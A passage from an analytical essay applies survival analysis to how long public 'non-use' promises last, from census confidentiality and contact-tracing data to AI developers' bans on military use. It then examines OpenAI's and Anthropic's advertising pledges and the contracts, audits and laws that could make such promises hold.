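| SafeWA: contact tracing only | Nov 2020 | By Jun 2021 | 7 months | Government assurance | State health department | No |
| Meta's Llama: no military use | Jul 2023 | Nov 2024 | 1 year 3½ months | Company licence | Meta | No |
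| German lorry tolls, first law | Apr 2002 | Aug 2003 | 1 year 4 months | Statute | Federal government, toll operator | No |
| OpenAI: no military use | 2021 or earlier | Jan 2024 | At least 2 years | Company policy | OpenAI | No |
| COVIDSafe: contact tracing only | May 2020 | Surviving at shutdown, Aug 2022 | 2 years 3 months+ | Statute | Australian government | – |
| Social Security files: confidential | Nov 1936 | Mar 1939 | 2 years 4 months | Press statement, then regulation | Social Security Board | No |
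| WhatsApp: "nothing" to change for users | Feb 2014 | Aug 2016 | 2 years 6 months | Company statement | WhatsApp, then Facebook | No |
| Anthropic: no mass domestic surveillance or autonomous warfare | Jun 2024 | Surviving | 2 years 6 months+ | Company policy | Anthropic | – |
| Six robot makers: no weapons | Oct 2022 | Surviving | 4 years 2 months+ | Joint pledge | The six companies | – |
| Google: no AI weapons | Jun 2018 | Feb 2025 | 6 years 8 months | Company principles | Google | No |
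| US census, 1910 | 1910 | Jun 1917 | About 7 years | Proclamation | Census Bureau | Yes, war |
| Eurodac: asylum claims only | Dec 2000 | Jun 2013 | 12 years 6 months | EU regulation | EU and member states | No |
| US census, 1929 law | 1929 | Mar 1942 | Nearly 13 years | Statute | Census Bureau | Yes, war |
| German tax number: mainly tax | 2003 | Mar 2021 | 17 years | Statute | Tax authorities | No |
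| German lorry tolls, second law | 2004 | Surviving | 22 years+ | Statute | Federal government, toll operator | – |
| US tax records of immigrants: tax only | 1996 | Aug 2025 | 29 years | Agency assurance, partly backed by statute | IRS | No |
| US census, restored law (individuals) | 1947 | Surviving | 79 years+ | Statute | Census Bureau | – |

This analysis excludes some well-known cases. The "sole purpose" statement about the Social Security number described its use but did not promise to limit it. India's promise about Aadhaar concerned whether it would be compulsory, and Britain's rule on innocent people's DNA required samples to be destroyed. Amazon, Microsoft and Axon attached a time limit or a condition to their promises from the start. People can reasonably disagree about whether DeepMind's promise about Google products and Sweden's law on newborn blood samples covered what later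 happened.

### Estimating how long promises last

Five of the twenty promises are surviving cases. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after a treatment, takes account of them. It estimates S(t), the share of promises that last longer than time t:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every lifespan up to t at which a promise ended

Here d is the number of promises that ended at that lifespan, and n is the number still "at risk", meaning those known to have lasted at least that long.

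One of the twenty promises at risk ended within a week, so S falls to 19/20, or 0.95. At six months one of the remaining 19 ended, which gives 0.95 × 18/19 = 0.90. At seven months two of the remaining 18 ended, which gives 0.90 × 16/18 = 0.80. So far, S equals the number of promises left divided by twenty.

The method departs from simple counting after COVIDSafe shut down at two years and three months. Its promise had not failed, but nobody can know how much longer it would have held, so it counts in n only up to that point. The Social Security promise ended at two years and four months, when 12 promises were still at risk instead of 13, so S became 0.65 × 11/12 = 0.60.

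| Lifespan | At risk (n) | Ended (d) | S(t) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 week | 20 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 6 months | 19 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 7 months | 18 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 1 year 3½ months | 16 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 year 4 months | 15 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 2 years | 14 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 2 years 4 months | 12 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 years 6 months | 11 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 6 years 8 months | 8 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 7 years | 7 | 1 | 0.41 |
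| 12 years 6 months | 6 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Nearly 13 years | 5 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 17 years | 4 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 29 years | 2 | 1 | 0.10 |

The median lifespan of a promise is six years and eight months, the age at which Google deleted its pledge and the survival estimate, S, first dropped to a half or below. Leaving out the promises that still stand would have given a median of two years and four months.

This median is very fragile. If Anthropic gave up its two limits today, the median would fall to two and a half years. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about sixteen months to nearly thirteen years, and even that range assumes a random sample.

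Splitting the promises by legal form gives a clearer result. The eight statutory promises (counting Eurodac's EU regulation) lasted a median of nearly thirteen years, compared with two years and four months for the other twelve. The IRS assurance counts among the twelve because it went further than the statute behind it. Moving it to the statutory group would raise that group's median to 17 years and leave the other unchanged.

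Adding the British, Swedish, DeepMind, Amazon, Microsoft and Axon promises hardly narrows the gap. The medians become twelve and a half years for statutes and a little over three for the rest. But with so few cases, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the original one about one time in ten, according to the log-rank test, which compares survival curves.

When nothing bound them to their promises, ministers and agencies kept them no better than companies did. Three of their six assurances had ended within seven months. It took two and a half years for three of the six company promises to end, and two of the other three are still in force.

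### Law and the officials who apply it

The fairest comparisons are between promises made by the same promise-maker about the same data. The US census promise lasted about 7 years as a proclamation and nearly 13 as a statute, and a world war ended it both times. Both versions of the German toll promise were statutes, but the first lasted 16 months and the second has lasted 22 years. The obvious difference is that the second was worded more tightly, so careful drafting may matter as much as having a statute.

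It is less clear that a promise lasts longer when the law is harder to change. The promise in the Eurodac regulation, which no single country could amend, ended sooner than the promise about Germany's tax number, which an ordinary majority could have changed at any time. Hungary's constitutional ruling against a universal number stood for 22 years, while ordinary legislation has protected individual census answers in the United States for 79 years.

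Scholars of constitutions disagree on a similar question, which is how much formal amendment rules matter. *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) finds that a country's formal rule for amending its constitution predicts change less well than its "amendment culture", meaning how often it has amended its constitutions. Tsebelis (2025), in *Changing the Rules*, replies that amendments are rare and minor only where the rules are strict. The census record fits the first view better, although it concerns a statute and is only one case.

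An agency's own culture can affect whether a promise survives. After the statute behind Social Security confidentiality lost much of its force in 1976, the agency, according to Crank, chose stricter rules than the general disclosure laws required for sharing data with other programmes, helping the police and answering court orders. Crank worked for the agency and was proud of its record, but the rules were public.

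Determined officials have often delayed demands for data without defeating them. In 1942 Congress passed the Federal Reports Act, partly so that agencies could share businesses' answers instead of asking the same questions twice. One clause let an agency pass on confidential answers if the recipient had its own power, backed by criminal penalties, to collect the same information. Statisticians thought this would help them share data with each other. Antitrust lawyers at the Justice Department later argued that their subpoena power met this condition.

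Justice Department lawyers wanted oil companies' figures that the Bureau of Mines had collected under a pledge of confidentiality. In 1945 a budget official complained that he had no power to make the department "stop pestering the Bureau of Mines". Anderson and Seltzer report that the Bureau held out until 1958, when it had to give the lawyers access.

The agency that collects American energy statistics was at first better at protecting its data. Around 1990, after oil prices had jumped, it refused to give the Justice Department individual companies' data for a price-fixing inquiry, and the department closed the inquiry without them. But in March 1991 the department ruled that the agency must release such data to any federal body that wants them for official use.

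None of these agencies was independent the way a court is. Presidents or their appointees chose the people in charge, so an administration could replace officials who resisted it, as Roosevelt's did at the Census Bureau in 1941.

### New owners and leaders

WhatsApp's promise is the only one in the table that ended after a company changed hands. Google dropped its pledge under the same chief executive who had published it, and Meta and OpenAI did not change owners before they loosened their bans. Two of the six robot makers have new owners, but neither is known to have broken its promise. 23andMe's buyer kept the old privacy policy.

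A sale can still matter a great deal if the buyer makes its money from the excluded use, as Facebook did from advertising. But Rockwell Automation had no obvious reason to arm Clearpath's robots. A new owner's incentive to break the promise is therefore more informative than the change of ownership itself.

A change of government can end a promise, but it doesn't always, and promises also erode without one. The IRS assurance to immigrants survived several presidents of both parties until an administration that badly wanted their addresses came to power. In Australia, the same ministers who had promised to restrict the tax file number widened its use.

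### Crises

Only two of the fifteen endings in the table followed a crisis, and both concerned the US census during a world war. The contact-tracing promises began in an emergency, but ordinary criminal investigations ended three of them.

In hindsight, it is easy to overestimate a crisis's role in ending a promise. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) found the same problem when they studied why countries replace their constitutions in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*. A civil war looks like an obvious cause once a constitution has been replaced. They therefore counted every crisis they could measure, including those that constitutions survived, and found that more than half of constitutions survive even major shocks.

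The census's promise of confidentiality looks less fragile when we also count the wars in which it seems to have held. The U.S. Census Bureau acknowledges that changes in federal law rolled back many of its protections in both world wars, but nobody has documented a comparable breach of individuals' confidentiality during the Korean or Vietnam wars, or after September 2001. The world wars were different because the government was trying to organise the whole population, which made a list of everyone unusually valuable.

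A crisis may also help an existing demand succeed. The FBI had asked for census records two years before Pearl Harbor. The Justice Department had sought the Bureau of Mines' oil data for more than a decade when Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Petrol prices rose sharply the following January, and Congress held hearings that embarrassed the Interior Department, to which the Bureau belonged. The Bureau gave way the next year. In both cases, the request would have been a better early warning than the emergency.

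### How useful the excluded use is, and how hard

To test whether promises fail when the excluded use is valuable, it is fairer to judge value by whether anyone wanted that use when the promise began. People usually judge it by the fact that somebody eventually broke the promise to get it, which makes the explanation circular.

In these cases, the usefulness of a forbidden use is a poor guide to how long the promise lasts. Google already had a military customer in 2018, yet its pledge outlasted those of OpenAI and Meta. German police have wanted the toll records for more than twenty years and still can't have them. Demand can also stay fairly constant while the outcome changes. The Justice Department sought census records for deportation cases in the 1920s, according to EPIC's *Census Privacy*, and the IRS handed over addresses for the same purpose in 2025.

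Some promises, such as those about COVIDSafe and armed robots, were hardly tested, partly because there was little to gain from breaking them.

A promise is more likely to survive when the system is hard to switch to the excluded use. WhatsApp offers a good comparison because its two promises involved the same company, owner and users. Linking phone numbers to Facebook accounts was easy, and WhatsApp soon did it, but encryption still prevents it from reading messages.

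Other agencies could reuse the Social Security number cheaply because of a decision made before any numbers were issued. In November 1935 the Social Security Board chose an identifier made of three letters and five digits without consulting other agencies, including the Census Bureau and the federal employment service, whose machines could read only digits. To read the letters, those agencies would have had to buy new equipment from one of two manufacturers that the government had earlier sued for dividing up the market. According to *The Story of the Social Security Number*, the Board met with the other agencies and settled on nine digits. This was a sensible way to save money, and it also meant that other agencies' machines could already handle the number when they later wanted to use it.

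Making the excluded use difficult seems to protect a promise well, though not forever. Germany had to connect about fifty registers to use its tax number as a common key, and in 2021 Parliament decided to do it anyway. Promises without this protection depend on the law and the people applying it, but they can still survive. The Census Bureau took only seven days to produce a list of Japanese Americans in 1943, and computers have since made such lists much easier to produce, yet the restored promise has no known breach.

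### Who would notice, and who would object

Reporters pinpointed exactly when Google dropped its pledge by comparing the old page with the new one, but the publicity did not make Google restore it. Exposure had more effect in Western Australia and Singapore, where it led to laws that banned or limited police access. However, comparing how long promises lasted is a poor way to test whether visibility protects them, because a promise broken in secret appears to have lasted longer than it did.

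Somebody must also be willing to act on a visible violation. Elkins and colleagues argue that a written rule can restrain even a ruler who commands an army. A citizen who objects to an abuse alone will probably lose, so each person's safest choice is to keep quiet unless others speak up too. A written constitution helps by giving everyone the same definition of a violation, so that each can expect the rest to recognise it. A ruler who expects a united protest may then decide against the violation.

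Google's staff fit this account well because the pledge gave thousands of them a common standard. Businesses also objected effectively to the 1961 ruling on their census forms, while Japanese Americans in 1942 and asylum seekers in 2013 had far less power to resist. The immigrants who relied on the IRS also had little political power, but other organisations sued on their behalf.

Organised groups don't always see a threat coming. In November 1942 a manufacturer of heating equipment wrote to the Bureau of the Budget in support of the Federal Reports Act. It warned of "grave doubt" among businessmen about whether agencies really kept reports confidential, but offered to lobby Congress for the bill. The antitrust lawyers later used the same Act to demand companies' records, and even the oil companies, which were as well organised as any group in the country, could not keep the lawyers out.

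### What the sample misses

Famous failures are much easier to find than promises nobody broke. A government department may have used a data file only for its original purpose for forty years without any news coverage. If ten overlooked promises had each lasted thirty years and were still in force, adding them to the twenty would raise the median from under seven years to 29.

Undiscovered breaches would bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the median describes these twenty promises but can't predict how long a new one will last.

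The cases are also closely related. Three come from one census bureau and four from contact tracing in the same pandemic. OpenAI, Meta and Google dropped or loosened their rules within thirteen months of one another, partly in response to the same pressures. Treating such cases as independent evidence makes the results look more certain than they are.

Promises written into statute may last longer partly for reasons other than the law itself. Parliaments tend to legislate when the public is already worried, and that worry might have protected the promise without a law. Governments that plan to widen a system later may also prefer to give a verbal assurance. On the other hand, governments may reserve statutes for the data they would be most tempted to reuse, in which case the comparison understates the effect of a law. Most of the company promises are recent, and none began before 2014, so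 none could yet have lasted as long as the older laws.

### Constitutions and election pledges

Researchers have much better data on two other kinds of public commitment, one of which is national constitutions. Elkins and colleagues recorded 792 constitutional systems in independent states from 1789 to 2006. Of these, 192 were still in force, and they treated those as censored cases, much as the estimate above does. Half of constitutions end by age 18, and only 19 per cent last to 50. The summary of their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a similar figure, with half lasting more than 19 years.

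About 7 per cent of constitutions end within two years, compared with six of the twenty promises (30 per cent). Most of the promises that ended did so within two and a half years. The risk of a constitution ending peaks at about age fifteen and then declines, according to *Are Constitutions like Marriage?*, a blog post drawn from the book.

The comparison is loose because a constitution can outlast a promise in it. In the 1990s, presidents in Brazil and Argentina had their constitutions amended so that they could stand for re-election. This ended the limit on their terms, but in the research each constitution still counts as having survived. Hugo Chávez could not get the change he wanted in Venezuela by amendment, so he oversaw a new constitution.

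The study estimates that a constitution that is easy to amend has a 70 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, against 13 per cent for one that is hard to amend. Easy amendment helps a constitution last because leaders can change the parts they dislike and keep the rest. It has the opposite effect on a non-use promise, which usually ends when leaders change the part they dislike.

Election pledges look much more durable than the twenty non-use promises, of which only about 54 per cent lasted four years. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, followed 18,743 pledges from 54 campaigns in twelve countries. Parties that entered government at least partly fulfilled 59 per cent of theirs. Most pledges are promises to change something, but governing parties also made 755 promises to leave things as they were, which are closer to promises of non-use.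 They at least partly kept 671 of these, or 89 per cent.

Part of this gap comes from how the researchers found their cases. They began with party manifestos and checked every testable pledge, so they included obscure promises as well as famous broken ones. Pairs of researchers agreed 93 per cent of the time on whether a party had kept a pledge, but 74 per cent of the time on what counted as a pledge. The arguments over the Social Security card and WhatsApp's advertising suggest that people also agree less on what counts as a non-use promise than on whether it was kept.

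Non-use promises are also judged more strictly, because a single exception breaks one, whereas a party gets credit for partly fulfilling a pledge. A pledge is tested only until the government leaves office, but a promise about a database may have to hold for as long as the data exist. Even if only 11 per cent of the remaining promises failed in each four-year term, about half would have failed after 24 years. Many of the people whose fingerprints or tax records are in such databases will live much longer than that.

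## How can an AI developer make a promise that lasts, and how can outsiders judge it?

Several of the promises that failed had a weakness that a careful reader could have found on the first day. Australia's Tax Office issued its brochure after Parliament had passed a law that contradicted it. Singapore's police already had the power to obtain contact-tracing data when the minister gave his assurance, and Meta could not take back a model once people had downloaded it. Seven questions help to find such weaknesses:

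1. What use does the promise name? A stranger should be able to tell whether a particular act would break it. "Weapons" is easier to apply than "overall harm".
2. Who is bound? OpenAI's military ban did not stop the Pentagon from trying its models through Microsoft.
3. Who may grant exceptions? A company that can grant them in private contracts can hollow out a promise without changing a word of it.
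4. Who can see a breach? It may be every user, an auditor, or only the company's own engineers.
5. What would a breach cost the company, compared with what it would gain?
6. How can the company change the text, and must it tell anyone first?
7. What happens if someone buys the company or the law changes?

### OpenAI's promises about ads in ChatGPT

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called advertising a "last resort" (Tubefilter, 2026). On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads on American adults using ChatGPT's free plan or its $8-a-month Go plan. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the company wrote that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would "never sell your data to advertisers", and that it would always offer a way to avoid ads, including a paid plan without them. It still cited its ad principles in *ChatGPT Ads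 expands to 26 new countries* on 21 October, when it extended ads to 89 countries.

OpenAI's promise of a way to avoid ads states most clearly what it covers, since anyone can check whether an ad-free plan exists, although OpenAI set no limit on the price. The promise of independent answers began as a description of how the system works. It became a commitment in February, when *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) listed independent answers among the things that "will always remain true".

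The promise about data is narrower than it sounds. On 30 April OpenAI updated its US privacy policy to state that it receives purchase data from advertisers and shares user information with marketing partners, who help it target ads on other companies' sites, according to PPC Land (2026). A spokesperson replied that OpenAI still did not share "people's conversations or other private user content" with advertisers, quoted in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI updates U.S. privacy policy to formalize data-sharing with advertisers* (2026). Both statements can be true, because OpenAI can give account details to a marketing partner without selling conversations to advertisers, but many people who read "your data" in January would have thought the promise covered both.

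The promises bind OpenAI only in how it runs ChatGPT, so it could put ads in another product on different terms.

OpenAI alone decides on exceptions to its limits on ads, and it made one within about three months. In January and February it wrote that during the test, ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April it stopped automatically keeping ads out of conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. The changelog of its *Ad policies* (2026) describes this change as "a more precise approach". OpenAI was still calling the ads a pilot in May, so the limit ended before the test did.

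The remaining limit is still worth having. Under the November rules, OpenAI doesn't place ads in conversations where someone reveals a sensitive health condition of their own or of a relative or close friend. Someone comparing dentists may now see an ad for one, but someone who has just told ChatGPT about a cancer diagnosis should see no ads in that conversation. The rules also exclude political campaigning.

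Outsiders can see the ads that ChatGPT shows. SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking software, ran 50,006 commercial prompts in July and found ads on 28.69 per cent of those it classed as healthcare. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* cautioned that the prompts were shopping questions, not personal health conversations, so the figure doesn't show that OpenAI broke its rules.

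A breach of the promise about answers would be much harder to see. OpenAI selects ads in a system separate from the one that writes replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). This makes an advertiser's text less likely to leak into an answer. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that users have no access to the training process, so they can't check whether OpenAI has adjusted answers to favour a product. Researchers could compare answers on free and paid accounts, but they would miss any adjustment OpenAI had made for everyone.

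A breach would probably cost OpenAI little in a case brought by its users. The terms require Americans to go to individual arbitration and cap damages at the greater of $100 or the past year's payments, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. A year of the Go plan costs $96, so the cap is $100 for nearly everyone who sees ads. OpenAI has much more to gain from ads, which were bringing in money at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, it reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Its main reason to keep the promise is that users might leave if they stopped trusting the answers.

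OpenAI can rewrite its principles whenever it likes and has not promised any notice. It does better with its detailed ad rules, which have a public changelog with eight versions between March and November. The log is useful because the rules change quickly. They banned ads for legal services when Search Engine Journal described them in August, but OpenAI allowed those ads in the United States before the month ended. But OpenAI has left the old sentence about health in its February announcement, which it updated with other news on 11 August, so a user who finds that page first will be misled.

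The principles do not cover a sale of the company. The Federal Trade Commission's position on WhatsApp suggests that a buyer would inherit the promise about data, at least for data OpenAI had already collected. The promise of an ad-free plan would be easier to drop. European law gives users some separate protection, because OpenAI relies on consent for personalised ads in Europe, though not for ads based only on things like the current chat and the user's location (Cornelißen 2026, *ChatGPT-Werbung*).

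Of the three promises, the ad-free plan seems most likely to last, because subscribers pay for it and it would be obvious if it disappeared. The promise about answers probably matters most to users, but they have almost no way to check it.

Anthropic made a broader promise in *Claude is a space to think*, that "Claude will remain ad-free." This promise is easier to judge, because a single sponsored link would break it. Anthropic argued that advertising incentives "tend to expand over time", and OpenAI's change in April fits that prediction. But Anthropic can also change its promise on its own, and has committed only to being transparent about its reasons if it does. The promise has cost it little so far. The company earned $16.3 billion from usage fees and subscriptions in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Programmatic Spain's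 *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that a stock market listing and heavy spending commitments could test its position.

### What a developer can add to its word

Deleting data, or never collecting it, gives the best protection, but an AI developer gives up a lot by doing so. OpenAI uses past chats to choose ads, and many users want ChatGPT to remember those chats. Courts can also override a deletion policy. In May 2025, a judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, and the order stayed in force for more than four months.

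A developer can also back a promise with technical limits. It can keep a model on its own servers, so that it can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, or encrypt conversations so that its staff cannot read them. But the developer can usually remove these limits itself. OpenAI's engineers, for example, separated ads from answers and could join them again, perhaps without anyone outside noticing.

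A contract lets someone other than the developer enforce the promise, but consumer contracts seldom give users much to enforce. A developer that wanted to be held to its promise could copy it into its terms of use, exempt breaches of it from the cap on damages, and let users sue together. It could also set a fixed payment for each breach, so that users wouldn't have to prove a financial loss. Few companies would volunteer for such terms, so a developer that offered them would be giving outsiders some evidence that it meant to keep the promise.

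Charters and boards protect a company's general aims better than they protect any specific promise. Anthropic must legally balance its shareholders' interests against a public purpose, which its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". That wording is broad enough for a board to approve or reject ads or a weapons contract. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue to enforce the purpose, so users can't.

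Anthropic also has a trust that elects most of the board and has no financial interest in the company, but its independence is limited. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a large enough majority of investors could end the trust. The October filing gives the founders a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. OpenAI's structure depends partly on an October 2025 agreement with state attorneys general. One critic told Fortune that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to change the agreement.

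Public changelogs take little effort to keep and are worth demanding, but the company writes the entries and will tend to call a loosened rule a clarification. Outsiders can check the entries against archived copies of the rules. Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* used archived copies to identify a change in OpenAI's ad rules, which the company confirmed. A changelog records a change only after it has happened, so it works best with a notice period that gives people time to object or leave.

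An outside auditor can look at things users never see, such as training instructions or the data sent to marketing partners. But auditors usually work for the company they check and answer only the questions in their brief. A 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required Facebook to hire outside assessors. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC found Facebook's privacy controls effective, although by then the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. When a company promises never to use its technology for a certain purpose, an audit should therefore check directly for that use, and the company should agree beforehand to publish the result.

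Joint commitments reduce the fear that a rival will take the business, but competition law restricts them. An engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe, but the US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to defend poor clients until the city paid them more. AI developers who agreed to refuse a military contract would have a better case than those lawyers, since they would not be trying to raise their prices. But they would still be competitors agreeing not to serve a customer, which would carry legal risk. It is safer for each company to adopt its own limit and then lobby with the others for a law, because US competition law generally protects joint lobbying.

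### How well developers have kept voluntary commitments

The best evidence comes from promises developers made to the White House. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as Ee and O'Brien describe in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect the models from theft and help people recognise AI-generated content.

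In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the public disclosures of each of the 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The average was 52 per cent in the first version of the study and 54 per cent in the published one. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. The average there was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

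These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guarded its model weights well without disclosing how would score zero, even though companies have good reasons to keep security details private. But the public can't rely on a commitment that nobody outside the company can check, so a low score is still a fair criticism.

The study is only indirect evidence about promises of non-use, because the White House commitments were all promises to do something, not to rule out a use. OpenAI deleted its ban on military work six months after signing the commitments, but this did not affect its score. No known 2026 study has rescored the companies by the same method.

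People who spoke to Transformer for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called voluntary commitments a good first step, because companies can adopt them faster than Congress can pass a law and legislators can see how a rule works before imposing it. That argument is reasonable for a year or two, but it gets weaker the longer Congress goes without backing the commitments with law.

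### Laws that can hold a promise in place

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. It has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead people acting reasonably, and that it concerned something that mattered to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. The FTC would have a strong case against a developer that sold data while promising not to.

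The Commission has also objected to companies that change a promise after collecting the data. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, had told customers it would not share their information. It rented the information to marketers, then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. In 2004 it settled with the FTC and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

As that sum suggests, a first offence can be cheap. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for deception unless the company has already broken an order or a specific rule, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of recovering consumers' money through the courts. Companies already under an order risk much larger penalties. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking its earlier settlement. The FTC can also seek the destruction of models, which could hurt AI developers in particular. In 2021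 the photo app Everalbum, which had kept pictures after telling users it would delete them, had to destroy the face recognition models it had trained on users' photos.

Consumers sometimes sue as well. In November 2026 a judge dismissed some claims over Anthropic's offer of "5x or 20x more usage" on its Claude Max plans but let key ones go ahead, according to *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026). Advertising law tends to reach specific promises like this more easily than general boasts. Unfortunately, a cautious legal department will therefore advise the company to promise as little, and as vaguely, as possible.

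European law goes further by banning some uses whether or not a company has promised to avoid them. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. Its bans include:

- AI that manipulates people, or exploits their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm
- scoring people on their social behaviour, where this leads to unjustified treatment
- building face recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
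- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks

A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It cannot exempt itself by changing its own website, but the EU's legislators can change the list. So far they have moved to lengthen it. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to add a ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Companies are due to comply by 2 December.

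Article 5 of the EU AI Act would cover a chatbot that pushed vulnerable users into ruinous purchases, but not ordinary advertising. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it gives no support to developers' limits on autonomous weapons.

American legislators have tried to fill that gap. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would stop the Defense Department from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. An older bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. It passed the House in April 2024 but not the Senate. Neither bill is known to have become law.

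Slotkin's bill would bind the military, so it would still apply if the military changed suppliers or a developer changed its policy. It could also strengthen the weapons clause in OpenAI's contract, which applies only where some rule requires human control.

### Changing a promise fairly

Some people object that permanent promises are unwise because nobody can foresee what a technology will be needed for. Good examples are Sweden's exception for identifying tsunami victims and the need to fire quickly at swarms of drones. Elkins and colleagues also found that easily amended constitutions tend to last longer.

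The objection is sound, but it justifies changing promises through an open procedure, not whenever the company likes. People who gave their data or support because of a promise have a stake in it, and a company that wants to change the promise is badly placed to judge alone whether the reasons are good enough.

Under a fair procedure, the company would give notice well before the change took effect. It would show the old and new wording side by side, admit that the new wording allows more, and explain what had changed in the world and who had asked for the new use. Data it had already collected would stay under the old promise unless the people concerned agreed otherwise. Someone outside the management, such as a regulator or a trust, could delay the change. An emergency exception could start at once but would expire on a fixed date, like Sweden's.

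The invented city health register shows why notice and a right to leave matter. Police access raised its value from 10 to 12 because the residents had already enrolled. Suppose the city had to announce police access a year ahead and delete the records of anyone who objected. If half the residents left, the register would be worth only 6, so the city would have no reason to make the change. If a war made police access worth 20 instead of 2, the register would be worth 15 even with half the residents gone, and the city would go ahead. The procedure blocks changes made for convenience but allows those with a strong case. It fails where people can't realistically leave, as with tax records, so protection there has to come from the power to delay.

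No developer is known to follow such a procedure in full, though practice has improved since OpenAI deleted its military ban without an announcement. Anthropic published a summary when it revised its usage policy in November 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the new version bans using Claude to build networks of fake websites that sway AI answers, and drops the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting by political campaigns. Companies often tighten some rules and loosen others in the same update, so a good summary would list the two kinds of change separately.

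A narrow promise is better than a broad one when the broad one rules out work that the developer will almost certainly want, because the developer will need to revise it less. If OpenAI had banned only the use of its technology to choose targets and control weapons, rather than everything under "military and warfare", the ban would have allowed its cybersecurity work with DARPA and might still be in force.

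But a narrow promise can also leave the company to decide what it covers. A ban on ads in sensitive conversations depends on software that OpenAI writes and can adjust to identify those conversations, a judgment that a ban on all ads wouldn't require. A narrow promise is worth more than a broad one only if outsiders can still tell when the company has broken it.

A developer could publish a short list of limits that it expects to keep even in a war or under new owners, and back them with contracts or law. It could list its other current policies separately, each with a date before which the company will not change it. OpenAI came close to this in February, when it distinguished the limits that applied "during our test" from what "will always remain true". But it gave no date for the end of the test, so users could not know how long the limit on health ads would last.
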